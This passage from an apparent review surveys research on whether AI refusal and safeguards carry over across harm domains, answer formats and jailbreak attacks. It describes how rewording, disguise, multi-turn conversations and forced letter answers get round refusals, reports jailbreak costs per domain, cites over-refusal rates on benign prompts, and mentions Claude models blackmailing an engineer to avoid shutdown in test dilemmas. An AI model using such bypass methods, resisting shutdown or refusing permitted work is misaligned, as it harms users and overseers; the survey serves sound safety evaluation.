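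The parts for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence had the largest effects on judged harm in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects. The other five, including fraud and malware, had little or no effect, so most of what marks a request as harmful in those categories appears to be in the general direction.

The three models ranked the categories in much the same order for judged harm, but less so for refusal, as the rank correlations show.

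| Effect on harmless prompts | Gemma and Llama | Gemma and Qwen | Llama and Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging them potentially harmful | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Refusing them | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

A model may also judge a request harmful without that judgment leading to a refusal. In Qwen, the part specific to hate raised harmful judgments by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals only 1.0 percent of the time. The part specific to illegal activity raised harmful judgments by only 5.1 points but caused refusals 7.1 percent of the time.

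Park and colleagues scaled the category-specific parts to the same strength before adding them, so their results don't show what share of the signal is general and what share is specific to a category. The experiment measures what each part can do, but a category's specific part might be small in normal use. The two kinds of signal are also less separate than the subtraction suggests, because adding a specific part at one layer usually pushed activations toward the general harm direction in later layers. The general signal may therefore depend partly on cues from individual categories, and it could be weak for a subject where the model has learned few such cues.

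*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) provides similar evidence. It tested whether the internal state that predicts refusal also reveals the type of harm. A simple classifier distinguished ten categories well, but it did nearly as well using only the model's first block, which suggests that much of the category information is just the prompt's topic or vocabulary. Park and colleagues' matched pairs are the better test because they hold the topic roughly constant.

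### Leaving a category out

A direct test of transfer would train a model to refuse every kind of harm except one and then measure refusals on the missing kind. Such tests are scarce, but Bosco and Srinivasan ran a version with their harm detector, excluding one category of XSTest from its training. XSTest is a list that pairs harmful requests with similar-looking safe ones.

The detector's AUROC is the chance that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With all categories in training, the detector's AUROC was about 1.00. When the hardest category was left out of training, a detector trained on the same model had an AUROC of 0.78 on that category, and one transferred from another model had 0.75.

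A fall from 1.00 to 0.78 may not sound like much, but it matters a great deal for a filter that must rarely block legitimate users. If the scores for harmful and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and the filter may flag 5 percent of harmless prompts, then

share of harmful prompts caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point and Φ⁻¹ reverses it.

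| AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% |
| 0.78 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 24% |

These catch rates are illustrative, since real scores may not follow bell curves. The 0.78 comes from the hardest category, so it isn't an estimate of the typical loss. Many of XSTest's categories are types of misleading wording, such as a violent verb with an innocent meaning, more than kinds of harm. Still, the detector clearly kept some of its ability on the missing category but lost much of its reliability.

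Researchers more often test transfer between lists. Orgad and colleagues chose parameters using AdvBench and tested the altered models on all 400 text items in HarmBench. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores for plain requests and for the strongest setting of one attack. Each average uses the most harmful of three attempts at each item.

| Model | Plain, before | Plain, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
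|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.080 | 0.001 | 0.425 | 0.239 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.078 | 0.006 | 0.286 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.103 | 0.006 | 0.240 | 0.013 |

The effect carried over well, except for Llama under attack. We can also infer a little about weapons from the averages. Chemical and biological items make up 14 percent of HarmBench, so even if they accounted for all of the altered Qwen2.5 14B's remaining harmfulness under attack, their average score would be 0.021 / 0.14, or 0.15. That is well below the original model's average of 0.286 for the whole list. The same calculation rules nothing out for Llama, because its average of 0.239 is high enough for every chemical and biological item to have received a full answer.

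AdvBench and HarmBench are similar lists. Both consist mostly of openly harmful requests, including many about malware and fraud. AdvBench, like HarmBench, also has weapons requests, including many about bombs. A method trained on AdvBench can do well on HarmBench because most of the same kinds of request appear in both, worded differently. Its success doesn't show what would happen with a kind of harm missing from both lists.

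### Training on the safety of the answer

Developers don't have to train models to choose only between full compliance and refusal. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. During reinforcement learning, one grader scores an answer's safety s from 0 to 1 according to a written policy for that category of harm, and another scores its helpfulness h from 0 to 1. The reward is

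r = h × s.

A fully detailed but dangerous answer (h = 1, s = 0) receives no reward, while a safe general explanation (h = 0.6, s = 1) receives 0.6. A refusal that offers useful alternatives can also receive a reward, so training encourages the model to provide the safe part of an answer.

Training a model to give safe completions could help with transfer, because a rule about which details would make an answer dangerous seems more likely to extend to new subjects than a habit of refusing certain requests. Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two otherwise matched models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They then graded the models' answers to about 9,000 prompts, which they drew from ChatGPT traffic and sorted into four categories: illicit wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and sensitive information.

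Safe-completion training maintained or improved safety in most categories. The larger gains came on dual-use requests about illicit wrongdoing and on openly malicious requests for hateful content. Safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to additional failures that were probably less severe. On requests about wrongdoing, human reviewers rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's.

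A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risk. The safe-completion model was more helpful than its matched counterpart but no safer, so the overall safety gain on dual-use requests did not appear in the domain where it would matter most. GPT-5 did much better than o3, its refusal-trained predecessor. Among the answers that graders judged unsafe, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. But GPT-5 was also a more capable model with different training data, so the training method may explain only part of the difference.

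These results show that a single change in method can improve results in one category, leave them unchanged in another and slightly worsen them in a third, even when training covers all three. They don't show what happens in a category missing from training, because OpenAI had a policy for each category and trained on all of them.

### Teaching cases and teaching reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, found a sharper contrast between narrow and broad training, though it concerned models' own bad behavior rather than misuse by users. In fictional dilemmas, Claude models sometimes behaved badly, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on examples of good behavior in similar situations reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind the behavior,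 the rate fell to 3 percent.

The team also trained a model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice helped as much as 85 million tokens of material that resembled the test. Training on cases like the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits of the model's behavior, while teaching the model reasons generalized better.

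The same thing could happen with a misuse benchmark. A developer could train on requests like HarmBench's, get an excellent HarmBench score and gain little elsewhere. But Kutasov and colleagues studied a model's own misconduct, with no user asking for harmful help, and the two problems may have different causes. Orgad and colleagues found some evidence that they do by studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as poor medical advice, starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Removing the parameters behind harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally. Teaching a model reasons may well help against misuse too, but that would need to be tested separately.

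### Recognizing a specialist request

For refusal to carry over to a new subject, the model first has to recognize the request as hazardous. Suppose it refuses only what it recognizes. Then

refusal rate = share of hazardous requests it recognizes × share of recognized requests it refuses.

Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of the hazardous requests it recognizes, whatever the category. If it recognizes 98 percent of the requests on a list, it refuses 97 percent of them. If it recognizes only 40 percent of an expert's requests, it refuses about 40 percent of those. The refusal mechanism is the same in both cases, and the score on the list would not reveal the difference in refusal rates.

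Most of the evidence for shared mechanisms concerns requests that models already recognize as harmful. Park and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. Orgad and colleagues chose parameters using AdvBench, where the harmful purpose is usually plain from the wording. These choices are sensible for studying how a harm signal works, but they leave out harmful requests that don't produce one.

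Small changes in wording can turn a refusal into an answer. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical information about igniting pyrotechnic material. The model refused the one that sounded more like a plan to cause harm and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

Specialist requests are harder still, because they may contain no suspicious phrasing. Yuan and colleagues report that most high-risk biology questions are dual-use. Judging the answer instead of the request helps when a user hides their intentions, but the model must still work out which details would make the answer dangerous. In advanced biology, that can require nearly as much expertise as answering the question.

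## What happens when the same harm is requested in another form

OpenAI's o3 refused one request for pyrotechnic information and answered another for the same information. Most benchmarks would have included only one of the two requests. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a systematic difference between the inputs a model receives in use and those it was trained or tested on. A refusal rate can be accurate for the requests on a list but misleading about requests for the same harm in another form.

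Someone can request the same harm in different words or ask for a different form of answer, such as a multiple-choice letter instead of an explanation. They can also deliberately rework the request to get past the safeguards, which is called adversarial pressure. An attacker can keep trying versions until one works, so under adversarial pressure a model's average behavior matters less than its worst behavior.

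### Fresh prompts for familiar harms

*SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) tested whether rankings on fixed lists hold up on newly written prompts. The benchmark's program has a language model write harmful requests based on a public database of real incidents involving AI and algorithms, and also produces reworded variants meant to keep the harmful aim. Each request must pass checks on its subject, its label as harmful and its quality. Three small models then answer the requests. The process runs for eight rounds, and each later round uses the previous results to avoid requests that are too easy or too hard to tell models apart.

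A second group of models answers the accumulated requests, and the program favors those on which these models disagree. If p is the share of models that respond safely to a request, then

separability = p × (1 − p).

Separability is 0.25 when half the models respond safely and 0 when they all behave alike. The program also rewards difficulty, variety and distance from older benchmark items, and it selected 1,768 of 4,656 candidates. Two people labeled a random 200 of these as safe, unsafe or borderline and agreed on 93.5 percent of them.

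Deniz and colleagues compared the results with aiXamine, a leaderboard that averages nine older safety tests. Seven test refusal, and two check whether a model's output contains harmful language. The measure of agreement is Kendall's τ, which counts pairs of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Without ties, the share of model pairs in the same order on both tests is (1 + τ) / 2. If τ is 0, that share is half, so the old test is no more accurate than a coin toss at predicting which of two models will do better on fresh prompts.

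| Older test or average | Kendall's τ with fresh prompts | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 0.658 | 83% |
| WildGuard | 0.636 | 82% |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 0.540 | 77% |
| Simple Safety | 0.448 | 72% |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.398 | 70% |
| LlamaGuard-2 | 0.366 | 68% |
| LlamaGuard-1 | 0.185 | 59% |
| Average of the seven refusal tests | 0.670 | 84% |
| Average of all nine tests | −0.016 | 49% |

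When the team split the fresh prompts into incident-based prompts and reworded variants, the seven tests' coefficients ranged from −0.06 to 0.68. The choice of list therefore matters a great deal, but a good list ranks models fairly well. HarmBench is among the better ones. Its τ was 0.644 on the ten models for which the team had scores, which means that 37 of the 45 pairs of models were in the same order.

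Averaging all nine tests removes the agreement with the fresh prompts, because the two output tests correlate negatively with them. So a leaderboard's overall "safety" score can be useless for predicting refusal even when most of its components are informative. As on the older lists, models that refused more of the fresh harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

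Refusal rates carried over much less well. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash all scored at least 93 percent on aiXamine's safety average but responded safely to only 52 to 70 percent of the fresh prompts. Some of this drop comes from selecting difficult prompts on which models differ, so the figures don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

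The safe rate also depends on the judge. When Deniz and colleagues had a second judge grade the same answers, the average safe rate rose from 75 to 96 percent, although about 93 percent of model pairs stayed in the same order. Their figures also conflict in places. Gemma 3 27B has a safe rate of 85.5 percent in the main results but 13.5 percent in the comparison of judges. The ranking of the models is therefore better supported than any single safe rate.

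SSP-Bench isolates the effect of form better in its privacy test than in its safety prompts, which change the particular request along with its wording. The privacy test put the same kinds of invented personal details into legal and medical documents and used six kinds of task to try to extract them. The average leak rate was 14.9 percent for the task that most resembled a database query and 93.9 percent for one that resembled ordinary editing. The order of the models also changed. GPT-5 mini leaked less than Claude Haiku 4.5 on the first task (0.0 percent versus 7.6 percent) but more on the second (93.4 percent versus 56.1 percent).

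### Answering with a letter

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It measures what a model knows, but people sometimes use the score as evidence of how safe the model is. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested that use of the score on two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They removed the answer options, reworded questions that depended on them, and asked each question several times.

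Llama refused about 10 percent of the open questions and Qwen about 1 percent, but both almost never refused when given the original multiple-choice prompt. Llama rarely refused even the multiple-choice versions of questions it had refused in more than half of its open attempts, and it chose the correct letter on these about as often as on questions it had never refused.

The list of options was not the main reason Llama refused less often. Epifantsev and colleagues measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", which opened 99.5 percent of its refusals and only 1.7 percent of its other answers. For questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, this probability was about 0.5 when the prompt listed the options but gave no instruction about the form of the answer. It fell to about 0.05 when the prompt also told Llama to reply with only a letter.

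The team also measured how closely Llama's activations matched its refusal direction. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and openly harmful ones about 0.34. The questions Llama usually refused scored 0.11 to 0.12 when open-ended and less than 0.04 as multiple choice. The team then disabled the ten attention heads (components that move information between parts of the text) that contributed most to choosing a letter. The refusal signal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had little effect. Choosing a letter therefore seems to compete with refusing, although most of the suppression remained after the ten heads were disabled. In Qwen, disabling the equivalent heads didn't restore refusal.

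Llama refuses almost no multiple-choice questions, but it refuses some open questions that ask for the same knowledge. The multiple-choice format also hides the difference between the two models, because both have a refusal rate near zero. But the letter of an answer reveals much less than an explanation, so giving it isn't necessarily a safety failure. WMDP's usual multiple-choice format is suitable for measuring knowledge but not refusal.

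Two 8-billion-parameter models are a narrow basis for a general claim, but other studies report similar results. According to Epifantsev and colleagues, *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) found that multiple-choice questions with only harmful options increased violations across 14 models, and *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that results on tests of matters such as bias and truthfulness shifted by 5 to 20 percentage points between formats. These findings fit Desai and colleagues' evidence that a benchmark's format affects how it ranks models.

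### Direct requests and deliberate attacks

*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) reports the most relevant test for catastrophic misuse. Kumar, Birur and colleagues at the AI security company Enkrypt AI gave ten commercial models 200 prompts split evenly among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each prompt had a direct version, a disguised version and a version using a stronger attack. Two people judged every answer.

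Across models, the median rate of unsafe answers was 33.8 percent for direct requests, 51.5 percent for disguised ones and 86.0 percent under the strongest attack. The widely quoted range of 2 to 96 percent covers all combinations of model and attack, with Claude Opus 4 having the lowest rate and Mistral Small the highest.

| Model | Direct requests | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17% | 86% |
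| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 84% |

Claude Opus 4 stayed between 2 and 28 percent across the three versions and Mistral Small between 89 and 96 percent, so their order never changed. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 swapped places, but their two-point difference under attack is only four prompts out of 200. It is safer to conclude that Llama's ten-point advantage disappeared than that GPT-4.1 became the more robust model. Once an attack works on most models most of the time, the ranking becomes less informative, as it does on a saturated benchmark.

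These figures date from the second quarter of 2025, and developers have since replaced most of these models. Not every answer counted as unsafe was useful, because Kumar and colleagues included replies that only repeated harmful content from the prompt and replies that gave harmful information under a warning. The size of the gap between direct and attacked requests on the same 200 harms should hold up longer than the individual figures.

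The gap between a model's safety with and without an attack varies a great deal. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* tested eight open-weight models on 264 prompts, first as plain requests and then under eleven attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent overall, with one of the largest increases on indiscriminate weapons. The three smaller models worsened by about 21 percentage points on average, which implies that the five larger ones hardly changed as a group. Three of the larger models were safer under attack.

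Those models may have learned to recognize the look of an attack and refused for that reason. This would help against familiar attacks, but it wouldn't show that the models recognized the harm any better. The team also suggests that some models may not have understood the altered prompts, or that the automated judges made errors. MLCommons tested 39 models on an earlier version of the benchmark, and none scored as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test.

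### Attacks that unfold over a conversation

An attacker who can hold a conversation with a model, rather than send a single prompt, can adapt to its replies. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single prompts with conversations on 15 closed models. The single prompts already included attacks. The table gives attack success rates for nine of the models, including all eight whose rates changed by more than 15 points.

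| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Only 23 of the 36 pairs among these nine models are in the same order in both columns, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.28. Agreement across all 15 would probably be better, since the other six changed less. Some reversals are large. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was 47 points safer than Nova Micro on single prompts but 42 points less safe in conversations.

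Conley and Chang used different prompts in the two conditions, so some of the change may come from what the attackers asked for rather than from the conversations. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that even a large lead on single prompts will hold up against a determined attacker.

### Whether attack results carry over to a retrained model

Testing with attacks gives a better picture of robustness than testing with plain requests alone, but a fixed list of attacks still covers only the attacks on it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether retraining a model from scratch would give the same results. They compared 150 one-billion-parameter models, all with the same safety training data. The models came from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 collections of text.

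Researchers gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, recorded how often it failed to refuse each one, and correlated these rates between models. The correlation was 0.984 for two models from the same pretraining run and 0.811 for two from separate runs on the same text. It was only slightly lower, at 0.779, for two from separate runs on different text. For models from separate runs, the same one of 91 attack templates was most effective on both models in only 27 percent of pairs.

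The overall level of danger was more consistent across models than the particular prompts that broke them. The 10 percent of prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run about 93 percent as often. These models are tiny by commercial standards, and larger ones may differ. Still, a developer who blocks the attacks that worked best on one model can't assume the same attacks will matter most for its successor.

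### What stays the same when the form changes

Of the shifts tested here, new wording changes the ranking of models the least, provided that the older score comes from a good refusal test. Forcing models to answer with a letter removes the differences in refusal needed to rank them. Deliberate attacks may leave the very best and worst models in place, but they can reorder those in between. Rankings on single prompts poorly predict rankings in conversations.

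A model's refusal rate doesn't reliably stay the same when a request is changed in any of these ways. No standard correction converts a refusal rate on direct requests into a rate under attack, because the change differs so much between models. In Cisco's data, the change ranged from a 35-point fall to a 55-point rise. Measuring how often a model would help with a weapon therefore requires testing it on requests about weapons, in the forms an attacker would use.

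## Safeguards built for a single domain

Developers of commercial AI services usually add filters and monitors to supplement the model's own refusals. Many of these safeguards cover only one kind of misuse, such as biological weapons. They can make a system hard to misuse in biology without making it any harder to misuse for fraud or explosives.

Developers have reasons to be selective about where they add safeguards. Every filter blocks some legitimate users, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that misuse may be easier to defend against in areas with few harmless applications.

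### What happens to a request

When a user asks for help with a dangerous pathogen, an input filter checks the request first. The filter is often a smaller model trained to recognize one type of content. If it flags the request, the service blocks it or passes it to a less capable model. Otherwise the main model receives the request and may refuse. Some developers also monitor the model's reasoning or its activations while it works. Any answer must also pass an output filter, and the developer may later look for patterns of misuse and ban accounts.

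If the user asks for a fraudulent investment letter instead, the biology filters do not flag the request, and whether the model complies depends mostly on its refusal training. Refusals in different harm categories may share mechanisms within the model, but an external filter protects only the domain it covers.

The effect of the layers multiplies. Let i, r and o be the shares of harmful requests that the input filter, the model and the output filter each stop, out of those that reach them. Then

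share of harmful requests that succeed = (1 − i) × (1 − r) × (1 − o).

Suppose that under some attack the model refuses half of all harmful requests in every domain. If fraud has no filters, half of fraud requests succeed. If biology has two filters and each stops 90 percent of what reaches it, only 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 of biology requests succeed, or one in 200. A biology request is then 100 times less likely to succeed than a fraud request. Real filters may do worse together than their separate test results suggest, because a request that gets past one filter may be unusually good at getting past the other.

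A difference like this barely changes the score on a general list. If a system refuses 90 percent of every category in HarmBench and its developer adds a perfect filter for the 56 chemical and biological items, the overall score rises from 90 to 91.4 percent. The random choice of 400 items typically shifts a score by about as much.

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) recorded how often four services blocked harmful requests before the model generated anything. The team, from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, assembled 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half are technical requests for information with little legitimate use, and half openly state a harmful aim. The team sent each request ten times, without trying to evade the safeguards. The table averages the results for the two halves.

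| Service | Biological | Cyber | Chemical | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 88% | 1% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 82% | 0% | 39% | 6% | 0% |

All four services block most biology requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also blocks most cyber requests, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocks almost nothing outside biology. A domain with a low block rate may still be defended, because the model may refuse or later filters may catch the answer. Claude Fable 5's perfect block rate doesn't show how its underlying model would respond, because the requests were blocked before the model could answer.

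### Hours of expert work

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. The prohibited information the jailbreak extracts must be roughly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. AISI's published times are for systems from 2024 and 2025.

The best evidence for a gap between domains comes from a single model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that defeating the model's safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harms. Davies attributed the 30-fold difference to the developer's dedicated work on a narrow set of biological requests. Such a gap can make public evidence confusing when a developer's safety documentation describes a robust model but users soon post toxic answers from it. Both can be accurate because they concern different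 requests.

Targeted work can also bring rapid progress. AISI tested the biological misuse safeguards of two systems released six months apart. The first took 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, while the second took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. AISI links this kind of progress to extra layers of safeguards and to finding and fixing universal jailbreaks faster. Progress has varied between developers. Davies said that recent models from different companies took about 30 minutes and 5 hours to break.

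Safeguards can cover a category unevenly. AISI found that, within some categories, systems resisted some malicious requests but answered others without a jailbreak. A good result on a biology test may therefore apply only to the part of biology the developer designed the filter to cover.

Greater capability does little to fill these gaps. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition that covered a range of misuse. The R² was 0.097 (a correlation of about 0.31), so differences in capability accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Davies noted that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust. AISI also warns that a more capable model can be easier to attack if its defenses don't improve with it, for instance when the monitor is much weaker than the model.

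Expert time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged. It depends on the team's skill and luck, and the published comparisons involve only a few systems. But luck alone is unlikely to explain a 30-fold gap on the same model. The longer times show that attacks became harder to find, though AISI still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested.

### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard uses dollars rather than hours as its unit of measurement. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75 percent of the requests in a domain. They tested 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random from known techniques, and an experienced tester chose the other 500.

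Testing every attack on every request would have required too many resources, so the team used three rounds. An attack first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others. The team then tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests. An answer counted as a success only if automated judges found it compliant, relevant and sufficiently complete.

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak is then roughly

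cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack.

The results for the four leading models date from June and July 2026. In the first column of numbers, a plain request counts as answered if any of ten tries produced a harmful answer. The last column gives the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Plain requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choice | Average cost |
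|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None found below about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | None found below about $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each withheld harmful answers to 359 of the 360 plain requests. They would score the same on a refusal test, even one made up entirely of requests about weapons and cyberattacks. But when the team attacked the models, it found 249 universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT. Failure to recognize the danger probably doesn't explain the weaker results. When the team asked the models to classify the requests, Gemini either labeled each of the 360 as harmful or blocked it, and Grok did so for 359.

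Attacks were cheap in every domain except biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. A stricter estimate allows for near-duplicate attacks and the cost of confirming that an attack is reliable. By that estimate, an attacker would need $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in each of the other four domains, but more than $14,200 for either model in biology. Biology is also the only domain in which both services blocked most plain requests.

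From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, resistance to universal jailbreaks clearly improved only in biology. The expert's attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, they included about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

The zeros in biology should be read with some caution, because the automated judges missed 33 percent of the successful biology attacks in a sample that people had checked. At that error rate, even an attack that worked every time would score 67 percent, below the 75 percent cutoff. The judges must do better on some attacks, since the ten on Grok 4.3 cleared the cutoff. They also missed 27 percent of successful attacks in explosives, where the team still found universal jailbreaks for both Grok and Gemini. Judging errors may therefore exaggerate biology's advantage, but they probably don't account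 for all of it.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok at $58 across all domains and $24 in cyber alone. It says the $58 attack extracted harmful information in every domain. The full results don't support this. A jailbreak counts toward the $58 average if it is universal in any one domain, and the team found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

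The figure of about $14,000 estimates the minimum an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists among attacks of this kind. It depends on how much the team searched and is the same wherever they found none, so it can't show whether Claude or GPT is better defended.

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which they say can work particularly well on the most robust systems. AISI's experts do adapt their attacks, which may be why by 2025 they had broken every system they tried, while FAR.AI's fixed attacks failed on two. FAR.AI's prices also apply only to an attacker who has its toolkit, and the team did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or useful in practice.

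A model's safeguards can change while its name stays the same. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported on July 1 that Fable 5 had returned with a new filter. In more than 99 percent of cases, the filter blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls on the model. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 about two weeks later, so its result may not apply to the service before the change.

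In FAR.AI's data, the average success rates of random and expert attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of a domain with either Grok or Gemini. A low-effort test using random attacks can therefore locate the weak points that a skilled attacker would exploit, provided it covers the right domains.

### Benchmarks aimed at serious harm

A list can cover more dangerous subjects than HarmBench does and still produce an average that hides differences between them. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 500 adversarial prompts written by experienced testers. Of these, 180 concern CBRNE weapons (CBRN plus explosives), 132 political violence and terrorism, and 188 criminal and financial activity.

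Each prompt has its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether the answer contains specific harmful content. Three language models vote on each question. If the majority vote is yes on three of six questions, the answer's risk score is 50 out of 100. Each adversarial prompt is paired with a benign one on a similar subject. For example, a prompt about repeating a famous robbery with modern technology is paired with one only about the robbery's history. A model's over-refusal score is the share of benign prompts it refuses.

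A general tendency to refuse helps explain some of the low risk scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest score, 14.1, but it also refused 21.8 percent of the benign prompts paired with the harmful ones. DeepSeek R1 refused only 0.6 percent of the benign prompts and had a risk score of 78.1. If an attacker could have picked the weakest of the 26 models for each prompt, the average risk score would have been 89.0.

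Knight and colleagues give risk scores by domain for five open-weight models.

| Model | Political violence and terrorism | Criminal and financial | CBRNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22.3 | 22.3 | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.7 | 46.3 | 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 61.8 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.5 | 59.0 | 61.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.0 | 78.9 | 77.2 |

No model's scores differ by more than five points between domains, and only Qwen and Mixtral swap places in the ranking. A test of resistance to fraud requests would have predicted these models' resistance to weapons requests very well. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave out separate filters, so these results probably reflect the models' own training. They suggest that a general score can be informative about a model without filters but misleading about a commercial service with filters for some domains.

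Results also varied within these broad domains. In FORTRESS, biology was particularly difficult for most of the 26 models, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.2 there, against 66.3 overall. In FAR.AI's tests a year later, biology was the best-defended domain for both Gemini and Grok. The two studies used different models, prompts and measures, and FORTRESS has only 30 biology prompts, but the reversal fits AISI's account of targeted investment.

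The current leaderboard, Scale AI's *Fortress*, also includes private prompts. It gives GPT-6.2 Astra a risk score of 13.43, Gemini 4 Neon 14.24 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.60. The margins of error are 1.35 to 1.92, so the scores barely separate the three models. They are also weak evidence about any one domain. If the full set has the same mix of subjects as the public one, Fable's 15.60 could come from scoring about 16 in every domain, or from scoring zero on CBRNE and about 24 on everything else.

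Scale AI's treatment of filters further complicates the comparison. A harmful prompt that a provider's filter blocks gets a risk score of 0, but a blocked benign prompt doesn't count as a refusal. A system might have a risk score of 20 in every domain and refuse 5 percent of benign prompts. If its developer then blocks every prompt that mentions a CBRNE subject, the risk score falls to 12.8 and the over-refusal score to 3.2 percent, given the public set's mix of prompts. Both scores improve, although the system can no longer answer legitimate questions about CBRNE subjects.

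FORTRESS also leaves out offensive cyber operations, because Knight and colleagues found it hard to set objective risk thresholds and to separate harmful from legitimate uses. A developer could add or remove a cyber filter with little or no effect on a model's FORTRESS score.

General lists can also make models look easier to misuse than they are. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) collects unambiguously harmful requests, such as how to construct CBRN weapons. Attacks were less successful at getting harmful answers to these than to requests from StrongREJECT, SORRY-Bench and Do-Not-Answer, another general benchmark. Developers may have trained their models harder against weapons requests, or requests with no innocent reading may be easier to refuse. If the second explanation is right, this robustness would not extend to dual-use questions from a biologist.

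A general score may therefore understate a system's resistance to openly harmful weapons requests, which developers have worked hardest to block. It may also overstate resistance in a domain that has no filter of its own, or to specialist requests that a filter doesn't detect.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model released under two names with different safeguards. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

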